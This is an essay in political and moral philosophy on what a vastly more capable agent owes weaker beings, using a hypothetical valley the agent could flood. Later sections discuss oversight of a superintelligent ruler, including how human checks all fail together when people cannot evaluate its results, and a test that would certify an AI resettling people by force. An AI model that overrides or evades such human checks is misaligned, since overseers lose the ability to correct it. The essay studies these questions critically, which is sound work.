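The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), took the newborn child as his model of responsibility. A newborn's existence is good, it could end at any moment, and the adults nearby have the power to preserve it. For Jonas, these facts create a duty to care for the baby, and the adults need only see it breathing to recognize that duty. The duty doesn't depend on the child ever repaying them. It covers the child's whole life and future, and the adults can't take breaks from it. Jonas thought that statesmen have a similar responsibility, and that modern technology extends it to future generations.

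On this account, the agent must keep the inhabitants alive and protect their future, as well as avoid cruelty. It may not look after the children for ten years and then stop.

The usual objection is that no fact about a baby implies a duty without a further moral premise. Jonas answers that the newborn is the one case where anyone who looks can see the duty. Most humans do feel it, but an extraterrestrial might see only a small, warm animal. Jonas could say that the extraterrestrial is missing something, as a colour-blind person does, but that assumes the duty is there to be seen. His parental model also fits the adults in the valley badly. Parents aim to make themselves unnecessary, but these adults will never catch up with the agent, so it would have a parent's responsibility for them for ever.

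Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, starts from the relationship of care. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she writes that everyone is some mother's child, meaning that each person has survived only because somebody looked after them. Those who depend on others have a claim to care, and their carers have a claim to support because they cannot fully pursue their own interests while looking after someone else. Kittay compares this support to the work of a doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after the baby.

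On Kittay's account, it would be wrong for the agent to take the infants out of the valley and raise them in comfort while scattering their parents, because the agent would have to protect the relationships on which the infants depend. The account gives a weaker objection to moving the whole community together, since the same people could go on caring for one another elsewhere.

Appealing to relationships is difficult because relationships are partial. Kittay uses human relationships to help explain why people with severe cognitive disabilities have stronger claims than animals with similar abilities. But the agent could say that other agents like itself are its family and the inhabitants are not. Kittay can reply that the inhabitants' claim rests on the care they have received, which the agent can recognise without having taken part in it. That seems right, but mice also nurse their young,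 so the reply may protect more of the valley's animals than Kittay intended.

### Trustees for beings that cannot speak

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon bases duties on justification. An act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A reasonable objection counts even if the objector could not enforce it, so the adults need no bargaining power. They could reasonably reject a principle that lets the strong take people's homes for a bit more electricity, because they would lose far more under it than the agent would lose without it.

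Mice and infants cannot assess principles, so Scanlon considers whether a trustee acting on their behalf could reasonably reject one. A trustee for the mice would presumably object to a principle that permitted drowning them, but Scanlon is unsure whether this test should cover animals. He thinks people clearly have reasons not to cause animals pain, but leaves open whether someone who ignores those reasons wrongs the animal in the way one wrongs a person. He is more confident about humans who will never be able to reason, because in his view being born to humans is a strong reason to count them among those who can be wronged in this way.

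A trustee still has to know how much the client's interests count. To judge whether it is reasonable to reject the flood on a mouse's behalf, the trustee must weigh the mouse's life against the agent's gain, and the idea of a trustee does not settle how to do that. There is also a conflict of interest if the agent imagines what the trustee would say, because it then represents both sides. Human courts often appoint a separate representative for a child whose interests conflict with the parents'. The valley's adults could speak for the animals and infants, though they too might favor their own interests over those of the mice.

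### When help costs almost nothing

Goodin and Jonas both hold that duties grow with power. Among humans, one obvious limit on these duties is the burden on the helper. A doctor who spent an hour on each of the valley's 1,000 inhabitants would need 25 forty-hour weeks, and most people think she is entitled to time off. If the agent could cure someone in a second, it could treat them all in under 17 minutes. Singer has argued that people ought to prevent very bad things whenever they can without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. Critics usually object that this demands too much of ordinary people, but that objection hardly applies to an agent that can spare 17 minutes.

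Small demands on the agent's time add up. Treating everyone in a million such valleys would take a billion seconds, or almost 32 years, and the agent might then claim some time for itself. But the 17 minutes needed to treat everyone in one valley would still be a poor excuse for neglecting them.

A more important limit is the inhabitants' interest in running their own lives, which too much help can harm. If the agent settled every quarrel and built every bridge before anyone had chosen a site, the inhabitants would be safe but have very little left to do. The agent could respect their interest by offering help and waiting for them to accept. This does not settle what the agent should do when they refuse and it knows better.

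### Mill's harm principle and its exceptions

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument against overruling people for their own good. Under his harm principle, society may use power over someone against their will only to prevent harm to others. The adults in the valley are harming nobody, so the agent could not force them to move somewhere healthier, let alone flood them out for its own benefit.

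Mill allows limited interference where people don't know what they are doing. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a risk, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. The rock dam doesn't fit neatly into either case. The agent knows it will burst and has time to warn the inhabitants, but they cannot follow the evidence. Mill's reasoning seems to favour repairing the dam, since nobody there wants to drown. Yet the same reasoning would often permit an agent that could always claim certainty to overrule them.

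Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two kinds of argument against paternalism in Mill. The first is utilitarian, and Dworkin thinks it supports only a presumption against interference. It relies partly on the claim that people usually know their own interests best, but a far more capable agent may know them better. The second argument is that choosing for oneself is valuable in itself. This is more useful to less capable beings, because even if the agent chose better for them, the choice would not be their own. Dworkin points out that this argument also permits some paternalism. Mill would not enforce a contract by which someone sold himself into slavery, because it would end his freedom.

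There is also some doubt about what paternalism interferes with. Cholbi (2016) observes that Mill's description of the harm principle offers two competing answers, one of which is a person's liberty of action. Mill also writes of exercising power over people against their will. An agent that could change what the inhabitants wanted might fit neither description, because it could leave all their options open and never act against the wishes they ended up with. Mill was worried about legislators and disapproving neighbours, who had no such power.

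Mill applies the harm principle only to people whose faculties are mature. He excludes children because others must protect them from their own actions as well as from outside injury. For the same reason, he excludes what he calls backward states of society, in which a whole people may count as under age. He writes that despotism is legitimate there, "provided the end be their improvement" and the despotism actually achieves it. Mill worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

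As an argument for colonial rule, this comes to:

1. People have a right to govern themselves once they can improve through free and equal discussion.
2. Some peoples cannot yet do this.
3. They have the potential to do it, and a more advanced ruler can develop that potential.
4. Therefore such a ruler may govern them without their consent until they are ready.

Here people's potential was used to postpone their rights, though philosophers usually treat potential as a reason to protect a being. The third premise made conquest look like education, and the word "yet" in the second allowed it to continue. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations applied the same reasoning to former German and Ottoman territories. It described their peoples as not yet able to stand by themselves and entrusted their "tutelage" to "advanced nations", without setting an end date.

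The comparison with children was false, because the people concerned were adults who already ran businesses, courts and families. It also suited colonial governments that profited from their subjects, because they could decide when those subjects were ready for self-rule, whereas parents cannot put off the date when their children come of age. Mill himself held that such rule was justified only if it improved people's condition, and the Indian politician Dadabhai Naoroji used official statistics to argue that British rule was draining India's wealth.

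The adults in the valley can discuss and learn from one another, so they satisfy Mill's condition for liberty, even though they will never match the agent. The agent might answer that nothing humans do counts as real discussion by its standards. Mill has no good defence against this, because he let one society judge whether another had met the condition. The children do need guardians, but guardians should use their power for the children's development and not for their own profit, and somebody else should decide when that power ends.

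### Wikler's argument about competence

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raises the same problem without empires. Most societies restrict some adults with cognitive disabilities for their own protection, for instance by preventing them from signing contracts. Wikler asks whether a much cleverer group could restrict ordinary adults on the same ground:

1. Ordinary adults may restrict people whose modest mental abilities put them at risk of serious harm.
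2. If what justifies this is the difference in ability, it justifies the same treatment wherever the difference is as large.
3. Enhanced people could be as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above the people they now restrict.
4. Therefore enhanced people could restrict ordinary adults.

The natural reply, whose appeal Wikler sees, is that competence has a fixed threshold. Many tasks require only a certain amount of intelligence. Someone who can understand a lease and manage a wage is competent to do so, and being brilliant would not make her more competent. A threshold would explain why gifted people have no authority over everyone else today. It would also let ordinary adults go on protecting people below it without having to accept the same treatment from anyone more intelligent.

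But Wikler also sees that society sets the threshold for competence. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes his observation that people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but become so when they move to the city. The majority arranges society to suit itself, which makes its less able members incompetent. Suppose that ordinary life in the valley requires a score of 30 on the invented scale used earlier, so the adults who score 40 and 90 are both competent. If the agent introduced institutions that required 60, the adult who scores 40 would need a guardian, and if they required 500, both adults would, even though their abilities had not changed.

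Wikler denies that everybody has a natural right to self-determination that would rule out all social arrangements unfavourable to the less talented. He therefore concludes that an enhanced population could be entitled to take away our rights, presumably with humane intentions. He wonders whether we should be suspicious of self-appointed guardians, or whether we object only because we would be the ones ruled ("do the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet?"). Hanson uses this to challenge anyone who thinks a superior mind justifies ruling others, asking whether they would accept rule by people with greatly enhanced minds.

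*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends a threshold of competence. It argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent ones, but does not let enhanced people restrict the liberties of normal ones. Most ordinary adults would want this conclusion, but its defenders still need to explain why the threshold should stay where it is if the tasks become harder.

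Part of the answer may be that whoever makes the tasks harder is responsible for the result. An agent that filled the valley with contracts nobody could read would have caused the inhabitants' incompetence, so it could not fairly use that incompetence as a reason to take charge. Even on Wikler's view, humane guardians leave people as much free choice as they can while still protecting them. The inhabitants are competent in the valley as it is, so if the agent wants to protect them from a world too complicated for them, the simplest way is to leave the valley alone.

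Competence can also be partial. An inhabitant might need the agent's help to handle a dangerous chemical, but not to choose a husband. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* recommends laws on limited guardianship, which can give people more freedom without removing the protection they need. It also favours dividing the role of guardian among parents, professionals and legal advocates. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that others can respect the decisions of people with marginal autonomy and still protect them from harm.

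### Knowing better and being in charge

Even an agent that knew best about everything might have no right to decide for others. A doctor usually knows more about a patient's illness than the patient does, yet may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult it, with warnings about its limitations, but not to let it determine a sentence.

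Being morally better may seem a stronger claim to authority than being cleverer. *Egalitarianism and moral bioenhancement* (Sparrow, 2014) considers drugs or genetic changes that would make some citizens reliably more moral than others. These citizens would appear to have some claim to a larger say in political decisions, and Sparrow, an egalitarian, counts this against the whole project. He adds that even a bogus science of moral improvement could help authoritarians justify their rule. Estlund's distinction applies here too, since someone can be morally better than others without having authority over them. But it shows only that authority needs some further basis, and people may disagree about whether good results could provide one.

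### The kindly treated pet

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have responded by trying to ensure that a superintelligent AI would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks this misses what is wrong with being a pet. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, as developed by Philip Pettit:

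1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, that is, without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions.
2. Someone under another's domination is unfree, even if the stronger party never interferes.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in human choices, and humans could not stop it.
4. Therefore humans would be unfree even if the AI were friendly.

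An agent that spared the valley out of kindness would still dominate its inhabitants, because their safety would last only as long as the agent chose. A dog that is free to roam the house similarly depends on its owner's continued permission.

One objection is that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow replies that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it when its reasons fail to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it, whereas a superintelligence would listen only because it chose to. Even if its makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, Sparrow argues, people would still be unfree if it could harm them should it ever want to, so it would have to be incapable of wanting to. Sparrow admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits. Sparrow also doubts that anyone could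 build such limits into a superintelligence, and warns that locking in its motives might also lock in a mistaken idea of what is good for us.

Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free from domination if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects humans to fail this test with a far more capable AI. They would try to please the AI, as cats and dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction.

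However, some dependence is unavoidable, and some of it is good. Lowry notes that everyone is extremely dependent at birth and many people are again before death, and argues that depending on others is not in itself regrettable. Giving and receiving care are among the things that make life valuable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks freedom requires self-sufficiency, but a republican can accept it because many dependent people have some protection from those they depend on. A neglected child may have relatives or a court to step in, and a patient can complain about a nurse, but nobody can step in for the inhabitants.

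A second reply is that the republican standard is impossible to meet. Each person in the valley lives among 999 others who could band together and seize her house. If the mere possibility of interference destroys freedom, she was never free. Republicans can answer that the 999 would have to agree on a plan, and that laws and customs make this difficult, while the agent needs nobody's agreement. This is a very large difference, though still one of degree.

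The concern about domination is also more useful to people who might create a stronger agent than to an agent that already exists. Sparrow concludes that concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. The agent in the valley cannot undo its own existence, but it could reduce its domination by giving up some of its power or by helping to set up others who could restrain it. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Inhabitants about to die in a plague, for example, might reasonably accept a powerful protector, though they would lose freedom by doing so.

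### Whether the governed could assess their ruler

Rost examines an arrangement meant to avoid the worst of this. A superintelligent system has authority over a limited area, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Human institutions keep control of everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. Rost assesses the arrangement on six dimensions, including legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination, and finds failures on four that would persist however people implemented it.

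Rost traces the deepest failures to an unstated assumption in theories of legitimate government that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The paper calls this cognitive comparability. John Rawls, for instance, requires governments to justify their use of power with reasons that citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes two ways a system can fail to meet this requirement. It may be opaque, so that people can't see how it reached a decision, which better tools might solve. Or its reasoning may be incomprehensible even to someone who can inspect all of it. Naoroji could use the British government's own figures against it because he understood them as well as the officials did, but the inhabitants could not do the same with the agent's calculations.

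According to Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this from its record, as someone may trust a doctor whose patients recover. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, but sees two problems. The system changes the world so much that people may be unable to tell what would have happened without it. It can also predict and influence the measures they use to judge it. To know whether a measure still tracks what they care about, people might need abilities they lack.

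These problems seem worse for some results than for others. Parents know whether their children are alive and fed, and people can count deaths without understanding medicine. If the agent governed one valley and left a similar one alone, people could compare the two, provided that it had not chosen the valleys or interfered with the second. They would find it much harder to judge a claim that the flood had prevented a disaster two centuries later. Rost similarly suggests that such a system should govern only where people can assess the outcomes.

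Several safeguards could also fail together. Rost argues that every check on a superintelligent ruler depends on the same ability to evaluate what the ruler has done, so losing that ability weakens all of them. With a central bank, one check can be weak while the others still work. A bank that explains its reasoning badly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. The limits on a superintelligent ruler's authority might also erode without any seizure of power, because legislators would have a good reason to give it another task each time it did well.

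An obvious objection is that Rost takes the standards from democratic theory, so a ruler nobody can understand is bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability and COMPAS partly failing on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right ones for a superintelligence, and someone who cares only about results could still reject them. Rost's better reply is that even a defender of rule by results needs some independent way to find out what the results are.

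### Judging an agent by how it treats simpler ones

People who had to decide whether to trust such an agent might watch how it treated beings weaker than itself. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose something like this under the name of the Shepherd Test. They take human treatment of animals as their model and look for four kinds of behaviour in an AI:

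- It cares for less capable agents, for example by teaching or protecting them.
- It influences and controls them for its own purposes.
- It uses them for its long-term interests, even at a cost to their autonomy or existence.
- It can give a moral justification for what it does.

Their main example is a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the home runs. Observers would see whether it frees the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, whether it leaves the toy broken to save effort, and whether it can explain its choices.

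Bouneffouf and colleagues write that an AI that passed would recognise and avoid the risks of "domesticating" humans, but their formal criterion doesn't guarantee this. It scores an agent from 0 to 1 on its use of weaker agents, control over them, care for them and concern for its own preservation. To pass, the agent must reach a threshold on every score, and the thresholds for use, control and self-preservation are well above 0.5. Moral justification isn't scored. The table shows two possible agents in the valley, with invented scores and with thresholds of 0.4 for care and 0.8 for everything else.

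| Agent | Use | Control | Care | Self-preservation | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the valley alone and helps when asked | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | No |
| Resettles the inhabitants by force and floods the valley | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |

The criterion makes more sense as a test for a dangerous kind of ability than as a test of good character, and Bouneffouf and colleagues describe the threshold as potentially dangerous. But they also suggest "Shepherd-compliant certification" for AI systems, which would be worse than no certification if the second agent could earn it and the first could not.

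Another weakness of the household example is that the cleaning robot, the toy and the simulated pet presumably feel nothing. A robot that lets the toy stay broken may have recognized that this harms no one, so we could infer little from its conduct about how it would treat people or the mice in the valley.
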